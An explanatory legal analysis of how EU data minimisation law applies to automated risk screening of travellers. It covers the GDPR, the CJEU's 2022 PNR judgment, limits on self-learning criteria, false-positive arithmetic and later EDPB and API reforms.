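# Data minimisation and automated risk assessment of travellers at EU borders

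## What data minimisation requires and why risk assessment wants more data

Data minimisation is the rule in European Union data protection law that anyone who handles personal data may use only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. The rule is in Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), which has applied to companies and most public authorities since May 2018.

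Automated risk assessment of travellers means using software to pick out people an officer should look at more closely when they book a flight, apply for a visa or reach a passport desk. Police units already run airline booking records through such software, and the EU plans similar screening in the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), a pre-travel check for visitors who need no visa. Nearly everyone in these records is of no interest to the authorities, but the software needs their data to find the few who are. The people who run it can usually think of another field, or another year of records, that might help. Whether the law allows them this extra data depends mostly on what "necessary" means.

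The data minimisation rule predates the GDPR. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe the regulation as a refinement of a 1995 directive that few companies obeyed because the fines were so low. The GDPR tightened the directive's wording, which required only that data not be "excessive".

### Article 5 word by word

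*Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) examines the three conditions separately, and they turn out to conflict.

The relevance requirement excludes data that have no bearing on the purpose. Biega and Finck give the example of an online shop that asks for a full date of birth to recommend products, which would be relevant only if the recommendations were based on astrology. At a border, the same data can be relevant to one check but not another. A traveller's occupation doesn't help an officer determine whether a passport is stolen, but it might help predict whether the traveller will overstay.

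Adequacy can require more data. A model trained on few records from some group tends to make errors about people in that group, and adding records may correct this. Similarly, an officer who compares only names will stop every traveller who shares a name with a fugitive, and adding the date of birth spares most of them.

The necessity requirement can only limit the personal data an authority uses. If the authority could get the same result with less personal data, or with anonymous data, it probably does not need the personal data it has. Biega and Finck add that the duty to minimise covers how sensitive the data are and how easily they identify someone, as well as their volume. On that view, pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes that a separate key can reverse, is a form of minimisation even though the number of records stays the same.

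Applying any of these conditions requires knowing the purpose, so minimisation depends on the preceding rule, purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(b) requires "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. Regulators have held that "improving user experience" is too vague to count. Biega and Finck think the requirement to specify a purpose is weak, since a careful lawyer can describe almost any lawful aim precisely enough to meet it. They think the ban on incompatible reuse constrains companies more. For example, a company that took an address for billing may not use it to tailor recommendations by location.

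Public authorities are in an easier position than companies because legislatures define their purposes for them. Recital 45 of the GDPR (one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles) leaves it to EU or national law to determine the purpose of public-interest processing. Under recital 50, an authority may reuse data even for an incompatible purpose where a law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest. A statute can therefore turn the booking details an airline collects to fly people somewhere into police data. The broader the statutory purpose, the less minimisation can limit the data used. Finding stolen passports requires few fields, but it is hard to name a field that could never be useful for "protecting security".

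The storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) applies the same idea to how long data are kept. Under recital 39, the storage period should be kept to a "strict minimum", with deadlines for erasure or review. Article 5(2), on accountability, makes the controller (the body that decides why and how to process the data) responsible for showing that it complies. A border authority therefore cannot wait for a traveller to prove that a data field is unnecessary.

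Article 25 requires controllers to build core data protection principles into the design and development of the system itself (Bygrave, 2017, *Data Protection by Design and by Default*). Controllers must take account of the state of the art and the cost of implementation, and the article names pseudonymisation as one suitable measure. By default, a system should process only what each purpose needs, which limits the amount of data, the extent of the processing, the storage period and who has access. Because the state of the art is part of the test, the duty can tighten over time, and a controller may now have to consider a method that was unavailable in 2018.

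Hoofnagle and colleagues note that the Article 5 principles, including data minimisation, still apply after a person has consented to the processing. Under recital 43, consent is also unlikely to be freely given when a public authority has so much more power than the person. Someone who must fill in a form to enter the EU has not meaningfully consented.

### Which law governs which border task

The GDPR is one of three data protection laws that matter at the border. Which of them applies depends on who processes the data and for what purpose.

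| Law | Border work | Wording of the minimisation rule |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Visa decisions, border checks, risk assessment by national ETIAS units | "limited to what is necessary" |
| Law Enforcement Directive (EU) 2016/680 | Work of police and other competent authorities against crime, including the screening of airline passengers | "not excessive" |
| Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 | Work of EU institutions and agencies such as Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency | "limited to what is necessary" in general; "not excessive" for operational crime-fighting data |

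One traveller's data can pass through all three. The ETIAS regulation itself places the ETIAS units under the GDPR, although much of their work concerns security. Belgium's constitutional court confirmed in *Arrêt n° 162/2025* (December 2025) that the GDPR applies when national units process applicants' data to assess risk.

The Law Enforcement Directive kept the older, looser phrase "not excessive", which a police authority might read as permission to hold data that are merely useful. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data processing by EU institutions and agencies, rejects that reading for legislation. Its guide for EU lawmakers, *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017), states that the test of strict necessity is the same in policing as in commerce, and that special rules for law enforcement do not justify a different assessment.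 The difference in wording still matters when an officer decides what to enter in a particular file, but much less when a court reviews the law that set up the system.

### Why the Charter can do what Article 5 cannot

Article 5 of the GDPR is a strong rule against companies. In October 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) used it to limit the personal data that Meta may use for targeted advertising (National Law Review, *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data*, 2024). Article 5 also binds national authorities. Because EU law takes precedence over national law, a national visa or border rule cannot be applied where it conflicts with the GDPR.

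A regulation such as the one that created ETIAS has the same rank as the GDPR, and the EU legislature adopted both. If the ETIAS regulation requires a unit to collect a field, the unit cannot refuse on the ground that the field is unnecessary under Article 5 of the GDPR. The legislature has already decided that the unit must collect it, and one ordinary EU law cannot invalidate another.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above EU legislation because it has the same legal value as the EU treaties, and the CJEU tests the validity of legislation against it. Article 7 protects private life. Article 8 protects personal data and requires that processing be fair and "for specified purposes", so part of purpose limitation has constitutional rank. Minimisation applies indirectly, through Article 52(1), which allows a law to limit these rights only where the limit is necessary and proportionate.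 Lawyers therefore have to restate a complaint about too much data as a complaint under the Charter. The Belgian court did this when it asked the CJEU about a definition in the ETIAS regulation, citing Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, read together with Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR.

The CJEU set out the test in a 2024 case about fingerprints on identity cards. In the extracts in *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024), published by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), the Court first asks whether the measure pursues a recognised public objective and can achieve it. It then asks whether the interference is strictly necessary, meaning that no measure that restricts people's rights less could reasonably achieve the same objective in an "equally effective manner". Finally, it asks whether the disadvantages are in proportion to the aim.

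The EDPS assesses necessity separately for each part of a measure, including each category of data, the people covered and the storage period, so one part may pass while another fails. Lawmakers should provide scientifically verifiable evidence. Convenience and low cost do not make a measure necessary, though a court may consider cost later, when it weighs proportionality.

In *Schecke* (2010), the CJEU applied this test and struck down EU rules that published the names of people receiving farm subsidies online, because the legislature had not considered publishing less, for instance by sorting recipients according to how much they had received or how often. But the Court found that the identity-card rules did not breach the Charter, even though they could reach 370 million of the EU's 440 million citizens and fingerprints are especially sensitive data. It declared the regulation invalid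 because the legislature had relied on the wrong treaty article, but kept the rules in force while the legislature prepared a replacement.

### Three kinds of automated assessment

How much data a border system needs depends on how it reaches a result, and there are three common ways.

The oldest method is matching against lists. The software compares a traveller's name, date of birth and document number with records of wanted people or stolen passports. Somebody has already recorded why the listed person or document is of interest, so the software uses the traveller's data only to establish identity, and a few fields are enough. Most mistakes come from shared names, spelling differences and out-of-date lists.

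Analysts write risk indicators to find people whom nobody has yet named. Each indicator is a combination of attributes that an analyst has decided deserves a closer look, and the software flags everyone who fits it. ETIAS will work this way, using attributes such as age range, nationality, city of residence, level of education and occupation. The system therefore needs facts about travellers' lives as well as their identities, and a flag means that a traveller fits a type.

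The third kind is a model learned from past outcomes. A computer receives records of earlier travellers and what happened to them, such as whether they overstayed or went home on time, and works out which combinations of attributes went with which result. It then scores new travellers. Nobody has to write the profile, but the method requires records of past travellers and their outcomes.

For this last kind, the data used to build a system must be distinguished from the data used to decide on one person. A finished model might use five fields about an applicant but have been trained on fifty fields about two million earlier applicants. Shortening the application form does not reduce the data already held on those earlier applicants, and deleting their records after training does not reduce what the new applicant has to provide. The distinction is less sharp for indicators written by analysts,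 who usually work from statistics on earlier travellers, which can often be aggregate figures.

Biega and Finck suggest that the two stages may also differ in law. Training an aggregate model might count as statistical processing, which the GDPR treats more leniently, while applying the model to an individual would not. This argument looks weak for border systems, because Recital 162 of the GDPR says that statistical results should not support measures or decisions about a particular person, and an authority trains a border model to make such decisions. Biega and Finck also point out that some methods cannot be cleanly divided into two stages, because the same person's data both train the model and produce that person's result.

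### Five ways the demand for data grows

Authorities rarely ask for everything at once. Demand for data grows along five lines:

1. More fields. Each extra attribute lets an analyst draw a narrower profile, or a model make a finer distinction. When the EU proposed adding facial images to the fingerprints in Eurodac, its database of asylum seekers, the EDPS asked for a proper study showing why one kind of biometric data was not enough.

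2. More people. A system that covers some routes or nationalities leaves others open, and those who build it will want to close the gap. Profiles of unusual behaviour also need records of ordinary behaviour for comparison. The EDPS regards a measure that covers part of a population or territory as less intrusive than one that covers all of it.

3. Longer retention. Old records let investigators trace a person's earlier journeys once a suspicion arises, and let analysts try out a new indicator on past traffic. Sometimes the reason is only tidiness. One argument for keeping Eurodac data for five years was that other databases did so, and the EDPS answered that those databases might have other purposes.

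4. Recorded outcomes. An authority cannot tell whether a flag was right unless it records what happened next: a refusal, an arrest, an overstay, or nothing at all. These are new personal data, and often more damaging than anything on the application form.

5. Linked databases. A link supplies new facts without a new question to the traveller. Staff assessing an ETIAS application in Belgium may, where necessary, consult five other EU systems, covering border crossings, visas, police and border alerts, asylum seekers, and the criminal records of non-EU nationals. They may also consult certain national databases.

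The first three multiply one another, so doubling the fields, the people covered and the retention period produces eight times the data. List matching mostly creates demand for wider coverage and more links, while indicators create demand for more fields. Learned models also create demand for historical data and outcomes, which the other two methods largely don't need.

The fourth line is hard to reconcile with strict minimisation, because accountability requires an authority to show that its system needs the data it uses, and it can hardly do that without measuring results. An authority that records no outcomes holds less data but has no evidence that the rest of its data achieve anything. Sampling may help, since carefully following a few thousand cases can provide an estimate of the error rate without a permanent outcome file on everyone. However, if the targets are very rare, even a large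 sample may contain none.

### Two readings of "necessary"

An authority will defend a new data field by saying that it improves prediction, and a critic will reply that the authority could have achieved its aim another way. They are using different meanings of "necessary", and both meanings have support in the law.

On the first reading, data are necessary if they measurably improve the system's performance at its lawful purpose. Biega and Finck discuss this approach, and the British and Norwegian data protection authorities have recommended a similar method, studying learning curves, which show how accuracy changes as data are added. The approach is useful because it replaces intuition with measurement, and an authority must drop any field that turns out to add nothing. Biega and Finck collect evidence from web search, translation, image recognition and product recommendation that the gains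 shrink as data accumulate, so the curve often shows where to stop. The reading also accounts for adequacy, since too little data leads to wrong flags. Leaving out a date of birth does little for a traveller if officers then question them for an hour because the system lacked it. Accuracy and fairness are also Article 5 principles, and minimisation does not take priority over them.

Unless someone sets a threshold, a field that improves accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point is as necessary as one that halves the errors. Biega and Finck also see perverse incentives. A controller may end up entitled to collect more data because it predicts the value of data badly, or because it picks an algorithm that needs a lot of data when one that needs less would have been enough. An authority also often has to collect a field before it can find out whether the field helps. The evidence that gains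 shrink as more data is added comes from services with millions of clicks to learn from, and it does not show when the gains level off for events as rare as a terrorist boarding a plane.

On the second reading, data are necessary only if no less intrusive method could achieve the purpose. Recital 39 uses this test, allowing processing only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means". The CJEU applied it in a case about French train tickets, described in its *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). The rail company SNCF Connect made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", partly so that it could address them personally. The Court called minimisation an expression of the principle of proportionality. Titles helped personalise greetings, but they were not necessary because, as the Court pointed out, the company could use a greeting that fits everyone.

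The main strength of the second reading is that it requires comparing the whole system with other ways of reaching the same end, rather than just comparing the system with and without a field. Those alternatives include methods that involve no profiling, such as better use of existing lists. The authority must also explain why the alternatives fail.

Its weak point is the phrase "equally effective". Almost any less intrusive method catches slightly less or costs slightly more, so an authority can argue that a method which misses one more target in a hundred is not equally effective. If that argument always worked, the second reading would be no different in practice from the first. The case law does not settle how much loss is tolerable. In *Schecke* (2010), the CJEU asked for alternatives that would "still contribute effectively" to the objective, which leaves room for a somewhat weaker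 one. The 2024 wording on fingerprints requires equal effectiveness, qualified by "reasonably", and the EDPS accepts alternatives that are "sufficiently and comparably effective".

The second reading is the more defensible account of the law, because the Court defines strict necessity as a comparison of methods. Performance figures are relevant to that comparison as evidence of how effective each method is. A claim that a data field "improves accuracy" is therefore not enough, because the comparison depends on which errors the field removes and how many.

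### What extra data would have to achieve

For rare targets, the answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of travellers who really are what the system looks for. Suppose 10 million people travel and 100 of them are targets, and the software flags 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented and generous to the software.

It flags 90 of the 100 targets and 1% of the other 9,999,900 travellers, which is about 100,000 people. Roughly one flag in 1,100 is correct. The rest are false positives, travellers wrongly flagged as a risk.

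The system is still much better than chance at finding targets. Among all travellers one in 100,000 is a target, and among those flagged it is one in 1,100, so officers who look only at flagged people search about 90 times more efficiently. That might be a sufficient defence of the system if a flag led only to a second glance at a file. But at ten minutes a file, the flags would take nearly 17,000 hours to review, and an officer who finds nothing in a thousand files in a row may stop reading them carefully.

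If better data cut the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, about 10,000 false flags would remain beside the 90 true ones. That would spare 90,000 travellers from suspicion and cut the review time to a tenth, but more than 99 flags in 100 would still be wrong. Improving detection would help far less. If the software caught all 100 targets but kept its 1% false-positive rate, there would be ten more true flags among the same 100,000 false ones.

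A short formula shows how far there is to go:

odds that a flagged person is a target = odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The odds before the flag are 1 to 99,999. The ratio in brackets is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, which gives odds of about 1 to 1,111 after the flag. For a flag to be right half the time, further information would have to be some 1,111 times as common among the flagged targets as among the people flagged by mistake. A field whose value is twice as common among targets only doubles the odds, so it would take eleven such fields, all raising the odds and each adding information the others do not. Ordinary facts about travellers rarely meet those conditions. Occupation, education, age and city of residence overlap a good deal, so a fifth field mostly repeats information already in the first four. And with only 100 known targets to learn from, an analyst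 who tries hundreds of combinations will find some that fit by luck.

Flags are more often right when the event is common. If 2% of the 10 million were going to overstay, the same software would correctly flag 180,000 of them and wrongly flag about 98,000 other people, so nearly two in three flags would be right. An authority that runs one system for both terrorism and overstaying can therefore quote a respectable overall accuracy that is almost no guide to how well the system finds terrorists. Purpose limitation helps here because it forces the authority to show that it needs each data field for each aim separately.

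Even a useful field need not be collected from every traveller. Suppose a field fits 80% of targets and 8% of other travellers, independently of the data the system already has. Used as a second filter on the flagged group, it would leave 72 targets and about 8,000 false flags. The authority would get the same result by putting the extra question only to the 100,000 or so people already flagged, about 1% of travellers, as by putting it to all 10 million. Asking in two steps delays the people flagged, and they may guess why. But where the delay is tolerable, the two-step method is equally effective and less intrusive, which is the kind of alternative that matters when assessing strict necessity. To justify collecting the field from everyone, the authority would have to show that it helps find the ten targets the first check missed among some 9.9 million unflagged travellers.

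## Airline passenger records and the 2022 judgment

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), a file with the passenger's name, route, payment and other details the airline needs to get them onto the plane. Airlines designed these files for their own business. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines flying to and from its airports to hand them over, and European governments soon wanted a similar scheme. Kuşkonmaz (2026), in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*, traces the European scheme from the Madrid bombings of 2004, through two unsuccessful or stalled drafts, to the Paris attacks of 2015, which sped up its adoption. The EU adopted Directive (EU) 2016/681, the PNR Directive, in April 2016 and gave member states until May 2018 to apply it. Under the directive, police units screen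 everyone who flies between the EU and the rest of the world.

### From booking to police file

Each member state has a passenger information unit, which is a crime-fighting authority or a branch of one. Airlines send it their records twice, first 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once everyone has boarded. The Directive lists 19 categories of data, including names, travel dates, contact details, payment information, the full itinerary, the travel agent, the seat, the baggage, the names of companions on the same booking, and all later changes to these details. An airline has to send only what it has already collected in the normal course of business, so the Directive adds no questions to the booking form, but most of the data is unverified.

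The unit must delete anything outside the list, along with any data that reveal a passenger's ethnic origin, religion, politics, trade union membership, health or sex life. Its software then checks passengers against databases, such as lists of wanted people. It can also check them against "pre-determined criteria", the Directive's term for risk indicators. A hypothetical example is a one-way ticket on a roundabout route, bought in cash the day before departure by someone with no baggage. The criteria must be "targeted, proportionate and specific", and the unit must review them regularly.

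A member of staff must review each hit individually before the unit passes the passenger's data to the police, customs or another authority on a national list. That authority may not take a decision that significantly affects the passenger based only on the automated result. Police can also request someone's records months later for a specific case.

Article 6(2)(c) lets the unit analyse stored PNR data to write new criteria or update old ones, and it prescribes no method. An analyst might compare the bookings of people whom customs officers caught smuggling with everyone else's, looking for combinations of details that are common among the smugglers and rare among the rest. The need for this comparison is probably the best technical argument for keeping data on people who have done nothing wrong.

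The Directive set the storage period at five years for all passengers. After six months the unit had to mask names, contact details, payment information and other direct identifiers. Masking is close to pseudonymisation, since the data stay in the database and a court or another competent authority can approve their full disclosure. If an officer finds that a hit was wrong, the unit may keep that result for as long as it holds the underlying data, so that the software does not flag the same innocent person on every trip.

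### The Canada opinion and the Belgian case

The CJEU had already examined a scheme of this kind in July 2017, when it found in Opinion 1/15 that a draft agreement for sending European passengers' PNR data to Canada was incompatible with the Charter. The Court objected to vague headings such as "general remarks", and to Canada keeping the data of visitors who had gone home without giving any sign of being a risk, but it did not object to the transfer of every passenger's data. Kuşkonmaz notes that the Court also found that the body supervising the Canadian authority was not independent enough.

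The PNR Directive had some of the same features. Two days before the Court delivered the opinion, the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, had asked Belgium's constitutional court to annul the law implementing the Directive. That law went further than the Directive required by also covering international trains, buses and ships, allowing the intelligence services to use the data, and giving border police and the immigration office access to some of it. The constitutional court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice in 2019.

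### What the Court cut away

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), in case C-817/19, upheld the Directive. The Court described the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance (paragraph 111) but found nothing that affected the Directive's validity (paragraph 228). It relied on the rule that, where the wording of an EU law allows several interpretations, a court should prefer one that is compatible with the Charter (paragraph 86). The judges therefore interpreted each part of the Directive narrowly enough to keep it valid. The titles of two commentaries, *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* and *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, suggest that these interpretations changed the Directive substantially.

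The Court first examined the headings under which passenger data were listed. It held that each heading had to be clear and relate directly to the flight and the passenger, and that five headings had to be narrowed.

| Heading | What the wording might have covered | What the Court allows | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Contact information | Also the person who made the booking, or an emergency contact | The passenger's own address, telephone number and email | 131 |
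| 6. Payment information | Other purchases | Payment and billing for the air ticket | 132 |
| 8. Frequent flyer information | The transactions that earned the status | Status and membership number | 133 |
| 12. General remarks | Anything airline staff typed | The listed details about children travelling alone | 134–136 |
| 18. Advance passenger information | Further identity data | The fields listed there and in an older directive on passport data | 137–139 |

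The Court narrowed heading 12, "general remarks", the most. The heading no longer covers a staff note that a passenger asked for a halal or diabetic meal. The Court accepted 14 other headings unchanged in a single paragraph (129), without asking whether a seat number or a baggage record has ever helped to find anyone. The EDPS would want separate evidence for each category of data, which is a stricter test than the Court applied. A closed list stops authorities from adding fields without a new law, but this one still contains nearly all the fields the legislature first put there.

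The Court was stricter about purpose, holding in paragraph 148 that fighting crime in general cannot justify so serious an interference. The Directive applies to terrorism and to 26 categories of serious crime, from murder to industrial espionage, where national law sets a maximum sentence of at least three years. A maximum sentence does not reliably show how serious an offence is, because many minor frauds carry a long one. In paragraphs 151 and 152 the Court therefore left it to member states to ensure that the Directive is not applied to ordinary crime.

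In paragraphs 153 to 157, the judgment adds a condition that is not in the Directive's text. The offence must have an objective link with air travel, "even if only an indirect one". Drug smuggling by plane has a direct link. The link is indirect when a murderer flies abroad to escape arrest, or when someone flies to a meeting to plan a robbery. The condition stops police from treating PNR data as a general register of people's movements, but "indirect" is broad enough that a determined investigator will often find a flight that qualifies.

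The Court also restricted which databases units may search. The Directive had allowed them to compare passenger data with any "relevant" database, which the Court thought could lead to data mining across intelligence files. Paragraph 188 of the judgment permits only databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert. Kuşkonmaz infers that units may no longer match passengers against the EU's visa and asylum databases. Even the Schengen Information System, the EU's main store of police and border alerts, would need filtering, because some of its alerts rest on European arrest warrants, which a court can issue for offences with a maximum sentence as low as one year.

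For flights between the EU and other countries, the judges did not narrow coverage. They reasoned in paragraphs 161 and 162 that leaving out some passengers or places of departure would let dangerous people avoid the check. The title of EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) shows how digital rights groups took this. By the judges' logic, every blanket system is necessary, because any exemption means missing the targets who fall within it.

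The Court took a different approach to flights within the EU. A member state may collect data on all of them only while it faces a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The period must be limited, and a court or an independent body must be able to review the decision. Without such a threat, the state may collect data only for particular routes, travel patterns or airports where signs justify it (paragraph 174). The Court held that the same limits apply even more strongly to trains, buses and ships (paragraph 286).

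The Court's different treatment of flights within the Union and flights from outside it is better explained by the law on border checks than by ease of detection. States may check everybody at an external border anyway, whereas the treaties promise free movement without border checks inside the Union. A smuggler flying from Madrid to Warsaw is no easier to spot than one flying from Istanbul. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. In paragraph 161 the Court counted faster border checks in favour of blanket collection, and in paragraph 288 it ruled that member states may not use PNR data to improve border control.

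The judgment's largest cut was to storage. The Court accepted in paragraph 255 that passenger information units may keep everyone's data for six months, because it takes time to search for people not yet under suspicion. After that, the units may keep a passenger's data only if there is objective evidence of a risk, such as a hit that an officer has verified. The Court found no connection, "even a merely indirect one", between the other passengers and the fight against crime. It rejected the five-year rule even though names were masked, because the authorities could still obtain the full data. If traffic is steady and few people are flagged, cutting storage from five years to six months shrinks the database to about a tenth of its former size.

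This also changes the data analysts use to write criteria. They now have six months of records on ordinary passengers, which may not cover both a summer and a winter season, and up to five years of records on passengers who once aroused suspicion. Earlier criteria selected many of those older records, so an analyst who treats them as a fair sample of offenders will tend to arrive at the same criteria again. One way to reduce this problem is to delete the records but keep monthly totals without names, such as the number of people who bought one-way tickets in cash.

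### Self-learning systems

The CJEU held in paragraph 194 of the judgment that criteria must be "pre-determined", and that this rules out machine learning in self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". The ban covers changes to the criteria and to their weights. The court reasoned in paragraph 195 that the opacity of artificial intelligence might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a hit. An officer could then not review the hit properly, and a passenger could not effectively challenge it in court as discriminatory.

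Lawyers have read this passage in two ways. On the narrow reading, the ban covers systems that rewrite their own criteria while in use. A unit could still train a model on stored bookings, fix its weights, have staff examine and approve it, and run it until they approve a new version. On the broad reading, the Court excluded machine learning as such, and people must write the criteria. Kuşkonmaz leans towards the broad reading, contrasting rules that humans design and code with algorithms that train themselves. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* interprets the passage as also limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria before any passenger is screened. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, emphasised opacity in his press release *Court ruling on passenger data*, which reported a ban on "black box" algorithms.

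| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model that adjusts its own weights after each flight | Banned | Banned |
| Large model, trained once, then fixed and approved by staff | Allowed by paragraph 194 | Banned |
| Short points score that a computer fitted to past cases, then fixed and approved | Allowed | Banned |
| Rule that an analyst writes after studying statistics | Allowed | Allowed, unless the statistics themselves count as machine learning |
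| Rule that an analyst writes from experience | Allowed | Allowed |

The wording of paragraph 194 favours the narrow reading. The phrase "without human intervention or review" would be pointless if the Court had meant to ban every learned model, and a model with fixed weights is pre-determined in the ordinary sense of the word. The broad reading is also hard to reconcile with Article 6(2)(c), which expressly allows units to analyse PNR data to create criteria. It would also be difficult to apply, because some methods belong to both statistics and machine learning. Logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how much each attribute raises the odds of an outcome, appears in textbooks of both.

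But the reasons in paragraph 195 apply to more systems than the rule in paragraph 194 does, because a neural network with fixed weights can be as opaque as one that keeps learning. Other parts of the judgment also count against opaque networks. Paragraph 206 requires staff to have objective criteria for deciding whether a hit is sound. Paragraph 210 requires that the passenger be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, though not necessarily to see them, and paragraph 211 requires that a reviewing court be able to examine both. The most defensible position is therefore that a unit may use a learned model if people have approved it and can trace each hit to reasons. This would probably allow a points score with six entries but exclude a large network whose developers can offer only a risk value, even if its weights stay fixed for years. The same question arises for ETIAS,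 whose rules the Belgian court has since referred to the CJEU.

The choice between learned models and handwritten rules affects how much data passenger information units want. Learned models depend on past bookings and outcomes, which the six-month limit makes harder to keep. Handwritten rules need less of this data, but they can rest on an officer's untested hunch.

### How often the flags are wrong

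The error figure in the judgment comes from a 2020 European Commission working document. According to paragraph 106, officers who reviewed the automated hits of 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six of the people identified had been flagged incorrectly. This is a share of the people flagged, and the judgment does not give their number or the number of passengers the units screened, so readers cannot work out from it what share of all travellers the software wrongly flags. The figure also combines two different kinds of mistake, false matches against lists (because of a shared surname, for example) and false hits from badly chosen risk criteria.

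The remaining sixth are people whom a unit thought worth passing on, not proven offenders. The figure also excludes the people the software missed, whom the Court mentioned in paragraph 123 without giving a number. The Court concluded that the errors limit the system's usefulness but do not make it unsuitable. In paragraph 124 it made the system's suitability depend on careful manual review. Reading six files to find one that deserves attention is manageable, and far better than the one correct flag in about 1,100 that a base-rate calculation can give for very rare targets. One likely reason for the better rate is that a list search looks for people the police already know.

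Statewatch's *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel* reports that Germany's federal criminal police received 548 million passenger records in 2024, which led, after review, to 1,525 arrests, or one for about every 359,000 records. The number of individuals may be much smaller than the number of records, because airlines send data on each flight twice and many passengers fly several times a year.

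Few passengers are criminals, so a low arrest rate among all passengers is to be expected. It is more damaging that, according to Statewatch, more than 67,000 people were flagged and searched before the authorities decided to take no further action, about 44 for every arrest. This ratio is not a complete error rate, because a search may have a result other than an arrest, but it does show that many innocent people are still stopped after manual review. Statewatch also quotes a former United Nations special rapporteur, who called the passenger-screening software that the UN distributes to governments "experimental" and complained that nobody had formally reviewed how accurately it identifies named people, let alone how well it profiles them.

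### Whether the data were needed

Governments defend the use of PNR data mainly by citing individual cases. The Commission's original proposal, which the CJEU recounts in paragraph 155, described human traffickers who checked in for a flight with false documents, and a drug and trafficking network that used its victims as couriers and paid for their tickets with stolen credit cards. Based on the 2020 working document, the Court accepted that automated screening had already identified passengers who posed a risk. When member states discussed the judgment in 2022, the Czech presidency of the Council wrote of "strong operational reasons" for continuing to screen flights within the EU, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*.

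PNR data allows checks that passport data does not. A booking shows who is travelling together and who paid, which may lead investigators from a courier to an organiser. PNR data also arrives a day or two before the flight, which leaves time to review a hit properly, whereas passport data came at the end of check-in under the older EU rules. Most importantly, criteria applied to PNR data can pick out people who are not on any list, which is the purpose the Court accepted in paragraph 159.

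Critics reply that a case solved with PNR data does not show that the data were strictly necessary. Showing that requires a comparison with other methods, which might have caught the same people. In the Commission's examples, a document check might have exposed the traffickers with false papers, and the bank might have traced the stolen cards. A list of successes also leaves out the cases where the data led nowhere.

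The reply is sound, but it does not show that the data were useless. The most useful comparison would be with passport data alone, which is enough for list matching. If most of the 1,525 arrests in Germany came from list matches, an authority could have made most of them without the payment details, baggage or travel companions, and could have deleted everyone else's data within hours. If a good share came from criteria, the case for the longer list of fields is much stronger. Statewatch's figures do not separate the two. In its discussion of necessity (paragraphs 125 to 228), the CJEU examines the limits of the PNR system in detail but never compares it with a system that uses only passport data.

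### After the judgment

Belgium had to act first. In its answers, the CJEU rejected most of the wider Belgian scheme. It ruled out use of the data by the intelligence services for their general tasks, storage of every passenger's data for five years, and a single database that served several purposes. It also barred the passenger information unit from approving requests for unmasked data, because the unit is too close to the police who make them. Under paragraph 294, only the CJEU may keep an unlawful national law in force temporarily. In judgment 131/2023, of October 2023, the Belgian constitutional court annulled parts of the passenger data law.

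Other governments were reluctant. Agence Europe reports that several delegations saw "significant disadvantages" in screening only some flights within the EU, and that the presidency wanted to explore alternatives that might comply with the judgment. Kuşkonmaz adds that most member states found it technically and organisationally difficult to select flights, and that some wanted new legislation on flights within the EU. According to Statewatch, most member states had still done nothing to comply in 2025.

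That spring the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how to comply in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). It tells units to delete the data of third parties on receipt, except for the billing details of someone who bought the passenger's ticket and the contact details of an adult who drops off or collects a child travelling alone. A state that selects flights within the EU should normally reassess its choice every six months, and the EDPB recommends software that automatically drops a route once the reason for including it no longer applies. The EDPB accepts that a small country with few airports may end up covering nearly all its flights, provided the authorities have assessed each flight individually. This gives governments that are willing to document those assessments considerable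 latitude.

The EDPB is more demanding about criteria. It wants units to check the link with air travel before the software runs, using facts and evidence; a police officer's subjective expectation is not enough. It also wants the facts behind a criterion to be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion at that stage. The CJEU had applied that standard later, when the unit decides after manual review whether to pass a name on. Applying it earlier would rule out many profiles, because a combination of booking details that is nearly always innocent can hardly support a reasonable suspicion. Units that rely on broad criteria will find this the hardest part of the statement to comply with.

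Two new regulations deal with advance passenger information (API), which consists of passport identity data and flight details. Under the PNR Directive, airlines sent these data only if they already held them, so many units worked with unchecked names. Regulation (EU) 2025/12 covers API data for border checks and replaces a 2004 directive. Regulation (EU) 2025/13 covers API data for fighting terrorism and serious crime, and prevails where it overlaps with the PNR Directive. Its Article 13 sets criteria for choosing flights within the EU, and the EDPB considers these criteria to be in line with the judgment.

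The regulations both help and hinder data minimisation. Verified identity data serve adequacy because they reduce mistaken matches, but the reform also requires airlines to collect data that they might otherwise only happen to hold. Kuşkonmaz describes the Commission's proposal for a central router, run by the EU's agency for large IT systems, through which airlines would send everything. Each national police unit would then receive data on the flights it had selected, without the airlines learning which flights those were. Keeping the selection secret means that passengers' details leave the airline even when no unit wants them. Kuşkonmaz also worries that border authorities may gain access for one purpose to data that the airline sent for the other.

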